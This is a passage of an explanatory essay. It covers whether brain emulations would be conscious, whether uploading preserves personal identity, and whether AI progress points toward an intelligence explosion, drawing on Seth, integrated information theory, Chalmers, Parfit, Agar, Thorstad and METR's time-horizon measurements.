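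Every cell stays alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts and maintaining the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Neither a car factory nor a computer produces itself. Seth argues that in living things, the process that produces experience can't be cleanly separated from the material that carries it out.

An emulation might model every chemical reaction in every cell, but it would not keep any cell alive. If a simulated neuron ran out of simulated sugar, the chip would keep running. Seth therefore expects that an emulation on an ordinary computer would have no experiences, unless computation turns out to be enough for consciousness. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, and thinks a machine might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense.

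Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and holds a minority view. His account is better at explaining why our feelings are about our bodies than at showing that only a living body could have feelings, since an emulated brain would make the same guesses about a simulated heart. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, supports research into Seth's view but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

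Some sceptics stay closer to functionalism. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in March 2026 that what a system does depends on its physical make-up in ways that matter to having a mind. He holds that if two systems did exactly the same things, inside and out, either both would be conscious or neither would. He can still doubt that an emulation would be conscious, because the computer would only calculate the flow of ions across membranes that takes place in a brain.

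Another possibility is that brains do compute, but in a way that software can't copy. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls computation "mortal" if it depends on one particular piece of hardware and is lost with it. He calls ordinary software "immortal" because it can move to a new machine when the old one breaks. Seth thinks that if brains compute at all, their computation is probably mortal, because constantly correcting errors, as digital computers do, would use far more energy than a brain has. The philosopher Wang applies the idea to uploading and argues that no copy of a brain's abstract organisation could reproduce consciousness.

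In an August 2026 essay, Belrose goes further and argues that nothing controlled by a program can be conscious, because people can copy, pause and reset a program, whereas a living thing changes irreversibly as it learns and forgets. Her argument would rule out conscious uploads because they could be backed up and copied, which is what makes uploading attractive. But it isn't clear why being copyable would stop a mind from having experiences. If someone invented a machine that could duplicate living people, nobody would conclude that those people had been unconscious all along.

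The June 2026 paper *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* also restates the functionalist case, answering the objection that a simulation is not the real thing. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth's essay with one by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who argue that "life is inherently computational". If they are right, consciousness could depend on life, as Seth argues, and still be possible in a computer.

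### A theory that depends on the hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives life no special role but has similar implications for uploads. Tononi starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being a unified whole, and infers that a physical system can have them only if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that the whole does more than the parts could separately. The theory's measure of this is called Φ (phi).

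A simplified calculation shows the idea. Take two switches, A and B, which are each on or off with equal probability. At every step, each switch takes the position that the other one had. If you know both positions now, you know both positions at the next step, which amounts to 2 bits of information. But A's position now tells you nothing about A's next position, and the same is true of B, so

whole − parts = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

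If each switch instead keeps its own position, you can still predict both, but each switch now accounts for its own bit, and

whole − parts = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

Switches that do not affect each other are not an integrated system. The real definition of Φ is much more complicated, but it also compares a whole with its parts.

In a brain, neurons physically excite and inhibit one another. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, the neurons are numbers in memory that processors read and update. The theory considers only the physical machine, where each transistor directly affects few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that the computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would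 experience next to nothing".

The theory would allow a silicon brain to be conscious if its chips affected one another in much the same way as neurons do. The result of gradual replacement would therefore depend on how the neurons are replaced. If the surgeon replaces each neuron with a chip and wires the chips together as the neurons were, consciousness could remain. If the devices only relay signals by radio to an ordinary computer that does the processing, consciousness should mostly disappear, although the patient would behave the same. Anyone who believed the theory and wanted to upload would have to pay for special hardware.

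The theory is very controversial, partly because this prediction is hard to test. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example from Tononi and Koch of two systems that do the same thing. In one, signals loop back and Φ is above zero, while in the other, which has more parts, signals only move forward and Φ is zero. Since both give the same responses, no experiment based on responses could show that only one is conscious. Chalmers has also questioned whether the theory rules out consciousness in ordinary computers. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports, he asked why they wouldn't have some Φ, given that applying the theory means searching all of a system's parts and levels of description for the highest value. They probably would have some, but a little experience in a few circuits would not make the uploaded mind conscious.

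### What follows for an emulation

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum compares what several theories of consciousness imply for emulation. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. Both theories describe what a state does, so an accurate emulation would be conscious if either were true.

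Block believes instead that consciousness depends on our particular biology, and offers evidence that experience goes beyond what the mind can use. In one experiment, people briefly saw three rows of four letters. They could report only three or four letters in all, but when a signal indicated a row after the letters had vanished, they could name three or four from that row. They seem to have seen all twelve letters, though they could not report most of them. Even if Block is right about this, it doesn't show that experience needs living cells, because a computer could also hold more information than it reports.

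Mandelbaum's own argument is based on chemicals that act on the nervous system. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse, and in people, drugs can cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome. He concludes that we must either accept a biological theory or place the functions that matter below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. Of these options, only a biological theory rules out a conscious emulation. Very fine-grained functions would make emulation much harder, but a perfect emulation would include them and could still be conscious.

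| View | What consciousness needs | Perfect emulation on an ordinary computer | Silicon neurons wired like a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | The right pattern of cause and effect | Conscious | Conscious |
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain | The program alone would not make it conscious | Conscious only if the chips have those powers |
| Pigliucci | Materials that can do what neurons do | Probably not conscious | Unknown without experiments |
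| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Probably life | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | A highly integrated physical structure | Almost no experience | Conscious |

### What experts expect

In the survey behind *Futures with Digital Minds*, conducted in February and March 2025, experts estimated the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Among the 66 of 67 participants who answered, the median estimate was 90 percent and the most common answer was 100 percent. Among specific kinds of system, brain simulations received the highest median estimate, at 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning systems. But participants gave brain simulations a median chance of only 15 percent of being the first digital minds, because they expected machine learning to develop faster.

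These figures depend heavily on who took part. The organisers, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, recruited participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, and professional contacts. They also approached people who had written about consciousness and AI welfare. Eighteen participants studied digital minds, eighteen worked on AI research or policy, seven were professional forecasters, and twenty came from philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

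For comparison, they cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, with about 36 percent accepting or leaning towards it. The questions differ, since someone can reject functionalism and still think that some computer could be conscious, but the gap suggests that a broader group would have been less confident.

### Why asking the upload would not help

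A perfect emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, and would pass any behavioural test the original person could pass. All the views in the table are compatible with this behaviour.

Trying the procedure on yourself would not settle the matter either. Suppose a surgeon replaced the visual part of your brain and you looked around to see whether anything had changed. The new part would send the same signals to the rest of your brain as the old one, so you would report that everything looked normal even if your visual experience had gone. Cochlear implants are not a test of this, because they replace part of the ear and leave the brain to do the hearing.

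An upload's claim to be conscious would still be better evidence than a chatbot's. If people talk about their experiences because they have them, an upload without experiences would need some other cause to say the same things. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology would then have to say that computation alone produces those words in an upload, while experience helps produce them in people. That is possible, but awkward to believe.

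Chalmers predicts that most people will stop doubting once they have friends and relatives who behave normally with partly artificial brains. He may be right, but their belief would not be good evidence of consciousness. Seth compares the impression that a machine is conscious to a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to people who have measured them.

Since nobody has a "consciousness meter", as Chalmers puts it, any evidence will probably have to be indirect. Seth describes new mathematical measures of whether a system's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing its finer details. Functionalism, the view that an abstract pattern is all that matters, would become less plausible if researchers found that the activity of neurons depended heavily on the chemistry inside them, and more plausible if it hardly did. Attempts to build silicon neurons would test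 the same point. If the devices always went wrong until engineers gave them something like a metabolism, Seth's view would gain a lot of support.

Anaesthetics could provide another clue, because they switch off consciousness in a living brain. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that they work by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If researchers found a drug that removed consciousness through the mitochondria while neurons went on signalling as usual, that would be strong evidence that signals alone are not enough for consciousness. But such a drug would be hard to identify, because someone whose neurons were signalling normally would presumably go on talking, and researchers could not tell that the drug had worked.

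## Whether the upload would be the same person

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Chalmers points out that if you had a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences as you, but the twin's survival wouldn't save you if you died. Philosophers call two things qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs to be numerically identical to the upload, or related to it in some way that is just as good.

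Suppose technicians scan Ruth's brain on Monday, and a computer starts running the copy that afternoon. The upload is conscious, remembers Ruth's childhood and believes that it is Ruth. Her body could then have one of three fates:

- The scan does no harm, and Ruth goes home.
- The scan does no harm, but Ruth dies of a heart attack on Tuesday.
- The scan destroys her brain.

The upload is identical in each case when it wakes. If Ruth goes home and stays well, she is still alive. If she has the heart attack or the scan destroys her brain, she is alive on Wednesday only if she is the upload.

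### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers's argument for pessimism starts from the harmless scan. When Ruth gets home, she will naturally think that she is the person who left that morning and that the upload is a copy. Her friends will probably agree, and will expect her to keep the house. The argument then runs:

1. If the scan leaves Ruth alive, the upload is not Ruth.
2. If the upload is not Ruth when the scan leaves her alive, it is not Ruth when the scan destroys her brain.
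3. So if the scan destroys her brain, the upload is not Ruth, and she is dead.

The heart attack makes the second premise harder to deny. If the upload was only a copy on Monday, it would be strange for it to become Ruth on Tuesday because her heart stopped in another building. If the scan had destroyed her brain on Monday, the only difference would be that she died a day earlier.

His argument for optimism starts from gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Ruth's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After one month she is surely still Ruth. If each month's patient is the same person as the previous month's, then the patient after a hundred months, who has no neurons left, is Ruth too. The surgeons could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to name a speed at which the operation would start to kill her. At the limit they replace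 the whole brain at once, which amounts to destructive uploading, so Ruth should survive that as well.

The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument has a false premise. The argument from gradual replacement resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you remove enough grains, no heap is left. Perhaps Ruth survives each month almost completely but is mostly gone by the end. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, because the slow replacement of matter in an ordinary brain might then be killing all of us.

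He has a better argument for slow replacement in particular. If Ruth stays awake throughout, her stream of consciousness never breaks, and it is hard to deny that one unbroken stream belongs to one person. This doesn't support instant uploading, which does break the stream. But people survive general anaesthetics, which also break it, so an unbroken stream may be enough for survival without being necessary.

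Chalmers thinks pessimists should reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace one plank at a time remains the same ship, while a replica built from new timber is a different one. He thinks optimists should reply that a harmless scan splits a person in two and that the person survives as both. His own instincts favour optimism, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

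### Whether a person can be sent

The philosophers Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider argued in 2012 that even gradual uploading involves a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new mind begins. Chalmers answered that there is no such moment, because the patient goes from fully biological to 99 percent biological, and then gradually less.

Chalmers seems to have had a different procedure in mind from Corabi and Schneider. He is right if devices take over from Ruth's neurons one by one while she goes on thinking. But if technicians collect data about her neurons and then start a program, Corabi and Schneider are right, and spreading the data collection over ten years makes no difference.

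Corabi and Schneider had another objection, which applies to any scan. Ordinary objects travel by passing through the places in between, but only a signal moves from Ruth's head to the computer. An advocate can answer that the signal carries the information that matters, but that helps only if Ruth is the information.

*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) argues that uploading can preserve a person only if minds are like novels rather than paintings. A fax machine sends instructions for printing another page, and the original stays where it was. Similarly, publishers can preserve a novel by scanning it, even if every paper copy burns, because a novel is an abstract object that can have many instances, and any copy of the text is as good as any other. A museum can't preserve a painting this way, because a painting is one particular thing and a scan saves only its image.

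If minds are abstract objects, a thousand uploads of Ruth would all have an equal claim to be her. Goldwater takes no position on whether minds could be like this. Some philosophers object that abstract objects can't do anything, but people act and love. An advocate could reply, he suggests, that the physical instances do the acting, just as an orchestra makes the sound when it performs a symphony.

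He also denies that gradual uploading is a kind of uploading. A patient whose surgeons replace her neurons with circuits becomes a cyborg, but she has not been transferred anywhere, just as someone who replaces a page bit by bit has not sent a fax. If he is right, Ruth's survival of gradual replacement is no reason to think she would survive a scan.

This works well against circuits that stay inside the skull. The version in which the devices gradually transfer their work to a distant computer by radio is less clear. Ruth's mind would end up running on that computer, although nobody had ever sent a complete copy. But she would face the same problem later, because moving her program to a new machine, or restoring it from a backup after an accident, would mean making a copy. Gradual uploading might therefore keep Ruth alive without giving her the protection against accidents that Moravec and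 Kurzweil looked forward to.

### What makes someone the same person

According to biological theories of identity, a person survives only if their living body or brain does. These theories imply that Ruth dies on Tuesday if she has the heart attack, and on Monday if the scan destroys her brain. They are harder to apply when surgeons replace her neurons one at a time. Defenders of these theories have to say that she dies at some stage of the operation, or gradually, although neither she nor anyone else notices.

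Psychological theories go back to John Locke, who imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler and bringing the prince's memories with it. On these theories, Ruth survives as whoever has her memories and character, as long as they came from her in the right way. That makes the upload a good candidate for being Ruth if the scan destroys her brain. If she survives the scan and goes home, there are two candidates. They can't both be numerically identical to the woman who arrived on Monday, because they would then be identical to each other, and by Tuesday one may be eating breakfast while the other is not.

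Goldwater also points out that "transferring" memories can mean two things. In Locke's story, the memories move because the soul that holds them moves, and a brain transplant would work the same way. A scan copies the memories' content but leaves behind the brain that held them. Feeling sure that Ruth would go with her transplanted brain therefore does not by itself give a reason to think she would go with her data.

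Under the closest-continuer theory, Ruth is whichever later being is most closely connected to her, provided the connection is close enough. If the scan leaves her alive, there are two candidates, and Ruth is the woman who was scanned rather than the upload. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024) defends this theory and concludes that people would survive both destructive and gradual uploading.

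Whether the upload is Ruth then depends on what happens to her original brain. If the technicians meant to destroy her brain but it unexpectedly recovered, the upload would not be Ruth, although nothing about the upload had changed. The heart attack produces an even odder result. Unless the upload can become Ruth on Tuesday, she survives if the scan destroys her brain immediately but dies if it leaves her alive for another day.

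Michael Cerullo, who works with two foundations that promote brain preservation and emulation, proposed in 2015 that identity can branch. On his theory, Ruth continues as both the woman at home and the upload. He starts from the fact that patients can survive losing half of their brain. He argues that if a person can survive with either half alone, it is arbitrary to say that the person ends when both halves survive separately. He thinks identity does branch this way when surgeons cut the main connection between the halves to treat epilepsy, though researchers disagree about whether such patients have two minds.

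Cerullo concludes that destructive uploading is better than non-destructive uploading, because a surviving original would still have to die. This is hard for Ruth to accept if she is already at home, because she won't have any of the upload's later experiences and its good health won't help her heart. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about this among supporters of emulation. Some think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one is a death. Others think people consist mainly of their memories, and that ending a branch may sometimes be acceptable if the memories continue elsewhere.

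The philosopher David Lewis allowed for branching by proposing that if a person is going to split, two people were there all along, sharing one body until they separated. On this account, no one has to be identical to two different people. The drawback is that the number of people who walked into the clinic on Monday depends on what the technicians did afterwards. Mark Walker rejects Lewis's account in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* and uses the distinction between types and tokens instead.

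The word "the" is a type, and each appearance of it on this page is a token of that type. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that what is important in personal identity involves both type and token. If the scan destroyed a person's brain, uploading would destroy the token but preserve the type, and Walker thinks someone could have good reason to accept that exchange.

People do care about types in this sense. A dying composer may care very much that her music will still be played, even though she doesn't expect to hear it. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller makes a related objection, which the blog post *Downloading Hauskeller* explains using James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The novel is the same book in any edition, but two people reading it at the same moment, with the same words in mind, are still two readers. If minds are more like readers than like books, preserving Ruth's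 type does not preserve Ruth.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate, argued that what matters in survival is relation R, the psychological connections that make us care about our future, rather than identity. These connections can hold between one person and two later people, although identity can't. On this view, Ruth has little reason to fear the destructive scan, even if the upload is not strictly identical to her.

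Parfit discussed someone who learns, soon after a machine has copied him, that he is about to die of heart failure. He thought that dying while the copy lived on was about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, Ruth would lose little more than Monday evening and Tuesday, which is no worse than forgetting them. Most people in her position would probably still be terrified. Parfit could say that the terror comes from a false belief in some deeper fact about who they are, but a critic could treat it as evidence that psychological connections are not all that matters.

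His view also leaves practical questions open. If Ruth has the same important relation to the woman at home and to the upload, it isn't obvious who owns her savings or who is married to her husband. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that society partly constructs identity. A court could decide who gets the house, but it is much less clear that it could settle whether Ruth has anything to look forward to after the scan.

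| Theory | Ruth goes home | Ruth dies on Tuesday | The scan destroys her brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | She is the woman at home | She is dead | She is dead |
| Psychological | Both have a claim | Both had a claim, and one is left | She is the upload |
| Closest continuer | She is the woman at home | She is probably dead | She is the upload |
| Branching identity | She continues as both | One branch ends | She is the upload |
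| Types and tokens (Walker) | Her type has two tokens | Her type has one token left | Her type survives without the original token |
| Parfit | What matters continues in both | What matters continues, apart from a day or so | What matters continues |

### A wager against uploading

If nobody can settle these questions, Ruth has to decide whether to upload without knowing the answers. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that she should refuse. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, replacing the question of whether it is prudent to believe in God without proof with whether it is prudent to let someone destroy your brain without proof that computers can think. If computers can think, someone who uploads gains a longer life and a far more powerful mind. If Searle is right that they can't, uploading is suicide. Someone who refuses stays alive either way, and can still benefit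 from any medicine and implants that leave the brain in place.

Suppose Ruth is healthy and gives the long life she expects in her own body a value of 100, and death a value of 0. Agar's example is someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think. If life as an upload would be worth V, uploading is the better bet only if

0.8 × V > 100, so V > 125.

Agar doubts that V would be much above 100. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would choose the better chance of the smaller prize, because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long and healthy life in a modestly improved body would satisfy most of Ruth's desires, few of which require a mind millions of times faster. V might even be less than 100, because a mind that had changed so much might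 no longer care about Ruth's children, which most parents would find chilling.

The 20 percent risk covers only the possibility that computers can't think. Ruth also has to consider that the upload might be conscious but not her. If she puts the chance that a conscious upload would be her at 60 percent, her overall chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and V has to be more than 208.

The answer is different if she is dying. Suppose she has a few weeks left, which she values at 2. If she thinks she has a 5 percent chance of surviving as the upload, and values that life at 100, the bet is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than she would give up. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill. He expects few people to be in that position, because he thinks doctors will probably be able to extend life indefinitely before anyone can upload. If uploading comes first,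 his exception could apply to many people.

The calculation for a dying person also assumes that nothing is worse than death. McKenzie and colleagues point out that an upload might run on a system controlled by someone who didn't care about its interests. This should worry Ruth more if she thinks the upload would be her. If she thinks it would be someone else, she still has a moral reason not to create a person who might suffer.

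In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy replies to Agar that a rule against doing anything that might kill you is useless, because too many ordinary actions might. Levy also thinks the risk from uploading is probably lower than Agar supposes. Agar's claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain is too strong. If V were 110 and the risk 1 percent, the bet would be worth 108.9, and Ruth should take it. But Agar also argues that thoughtful people can't put the risk that low while philosophers still disagree. The wager is therefore persuasive for a healthy person with serious doubts, but much less so for someone with slight ones.

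People who arrange to have their brains preserved already face a version of this choice, and Chalmers points out that they may need a view on identity to write their instructions. If future doctors could restart the original brain, he thinks the patient would be like someone waking from a long coma. Patients who believe they would survive only in their original brain should ask for it to be restarted and forbid any scan that would destroy it. Those who think they would survive as an upload can let the technicians use whichever method works first.

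### What philosophers and practitioners believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, and 27.5 percent thought the person would survive. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the survey. They put the uploading question to a random sixth of them and to anyone who chose to answer extra questions, so philosophers with a particular interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

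Philosophers who answered "death" may have thought the upload would be unconscious or that it would be someone else. The survey's question about a teletransporter helps to separate these reasons. The machine destroys a person and uses new matter to build a copy with an ordinary living brain. In that case, 40 percent chose death and 35 percent chose survival. The difference between the answers on uploading and teletransportation suggests that some opposition to uploading comes from doubts about computers, though many philosophers also doubt that any copy would be the same person.

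Psychological theories of identity had the most support, at 44 percent, compared with 19 percent for biological theories. Not all supporters of a psychological theory think that people could survive as copies. In the 2009 survey, according to Chalmers, 67 percent of them said that a person would survive the teletransporter and 22 percent said that the person would die. Among supporters of a biological theory, 12 percent said that the person would survive and 70 percent said that the person would die.

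People who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, are far more optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal whole brain emulation would be a genuine revival with continuous experience. Five leaned against or rejected this, and one was unsure.

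That group is tiny and was recruited through a conference and personal contacts. Some of its members have a financial interest in the field, so it is surprising that nearly a quarter of the group doubted that emulation would revive anyone. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of cryonicists, who plan to have their bodies or brains stored at very low temperatures. About half of them thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling, since it seems to mean that they would be as willing to risk their own death now as the upload's death in two centuries.

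Asking uploads would not settle whether they are the same people as the originals, or whether they are conscious. One of the biostasis practitioners remarked that a faithful emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset to discover that it was running on a computer. If Ruth survived the scan, she and the upload would both insist that they were Ruth and give the same reasons.

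## Whether AI progress is leading to an intelligence explosion

Good and Chalmers argued that machines able to improve machines could far surpass human intelligence. Chalmers noted that this depends on whether each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large. Forecasters have since turned that condition into a simple model, and in 2026 AI companies published some of the first measurements relevant to whether it holds.

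### The condition for a runaway loop

Suppose AI does all the research that improves AI, using a fixed stock of computers. Define the AI's quality as the amount of research it can do in a day, so that AI of twice the quality does twice as much. Let r be the number of times quality doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

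If r = 2, total research must grow by a factor of about 1.41 for quality to double. Each doubling then needs 1.41 times as much new research as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long. If r = 0.5, total research must quadruple for quality to double. Each doubling then needs four times as much new research as the last, so it takes twice as long even though the AI works twice as fast.

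| Value of r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If r = 2, as in Solomonoff's argument about speed, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, here about 41 months, if there were no physical limits. If r is below 1, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work. r could also change, so progress might accelerate at first and then slow once the AI had used up the easier ideas.

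Nobody has reliably measured r for today's AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used values from 0.4 to 3.6 in his 2025 modelling, with 1.2 in the middle. At 1.2, successive doublings would take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, which is a gentle acceleration. At 0.4, the second doubling would take almost three years.

A shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion even if r is high. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, so researchers who are twice as good may not get twice as much done. Suppose they get only 1.41 times as much done because they spend so long waiting for results. With r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the work goes 1.41 times as fast, so every doubling takes 12 months.

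### Whether ideas become too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks we should consider an intelligence explosion unlikely unless much stronger evidence for it emerges. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Riley Harris summarises for the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. His main example is Moore's law, the rough rule that the capacity of computer hardware doubles every two years. The industry kept to it from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research. By one leading estimate, research became eighteen times less productive over that period.

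This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew about eighteenfold, or roughly four doublings. If total research grew at a similar rate, r for computer chips was about 21 ÷ 4, or 5. That figure doesn't apply to AI, since a chip with twice the transistors doesn't do twice the research, but it does show that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. A commenter on Harris's summary makes the same point about models of economic growth. Another replies that Thorstad never presented diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of several reasons for doubt that he thinks believers in an intelligence explosion need to overcome.

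Thorstad also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and computers plainly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. But whether the gains look linear depends on how people measure performance. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, which is as much a problem for Chalmers's argument as for Thorstad's.

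Another of his objections is that AI progress needs many inputs at once, and the slowest to improve could hold back the rest. Critics answer that researchers can often substitute one input for another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computers to generate more. That is a good reply to the claim that any single shortage would stop progress, but substitution usually gets harder the more researchers rely on it.

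Thorstad's objection to the evidence is harder to answer. Chalmers supported his premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, who could not have designed a computer. Thorstad replies that the comparison shows at most that greater intelligence brought a large gain in design ability at one point on the scale, whereas an explosion requires this at every step. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and did not design a computer either. One commenter argues that humans must be "pretty close to the stupidest possible things" able to design something smarter than themselves. If so, intelligence far above ours is possible, but that doesn't show how quickly machines would reach it.

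### Whether automated research improves only what it can measure

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without becoming equally good at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

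Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Language models are good at programming partly because the internet is full of programs, which are examples of the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess computer on commentary instead of games. He thinks more efficient learning would not help much, because the relevant data for many tasks does not exist.

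Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap. An AI researcher can't tell whether its new model would run a company well without giving it a company to run. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. He adds that some information exists only after people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so no simulation can contain the answer.

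The argument is much stronger against a sudden leap in medicine or business than against a runaway loop in AI research. AI developers can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text without leaving the data centre. A loop that improved only such things could still produce a very powerful AI researcher. That researcher might then invent a way of learning new jobs quickly, as an intelligent person does in an unfamiliar workplace. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But companies already sell their models to people with real problems, so the isolated data centre he describes is an extreme case. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will depend on slow and expensive use of AI in the world.

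### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

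That is much faster than the threefold annual growth before 2024, but growth may no longer be accelerating. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* had already put it at about tenfold a year. The post attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. By November growth had neither slowed nor clearly sped up.

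The time horizon scale can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the earlier rise was therefore less impressive than it looked. This can't explain progress since March 2025, because the best models had already passed that range by then.

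Results from real work are far weaker than the 27-hour horizon from the tests would suggest. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report from OpenAI, estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

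Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work is enormous and growing. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could complete tasks of nearly 27 hours 80 percent of the time. He says this is 133 times the length implied by OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some tasks in a real workplace are impossible or badly specified. If a quarter of them were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent on tasks of any length. But working out which tasks are possible is part of research, so Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat the task length estimated from benchmarks as the length of job one can hand over to AI.

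AI has also advanced in mathematics. By August 2026, OpenAI had reported progress on long-unsolved questions in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Such results are consistent with Reed's argument, because a program can check each step of a formal proof, which makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects to practise without contact with the outside world.

METR's results on harder-to-score tasks partly support him. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may be temporary.

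People still make most of the decisions about which research is worth doing, which is the judgment that matters most for a loop in which AI improves AI. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' work, while staff set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

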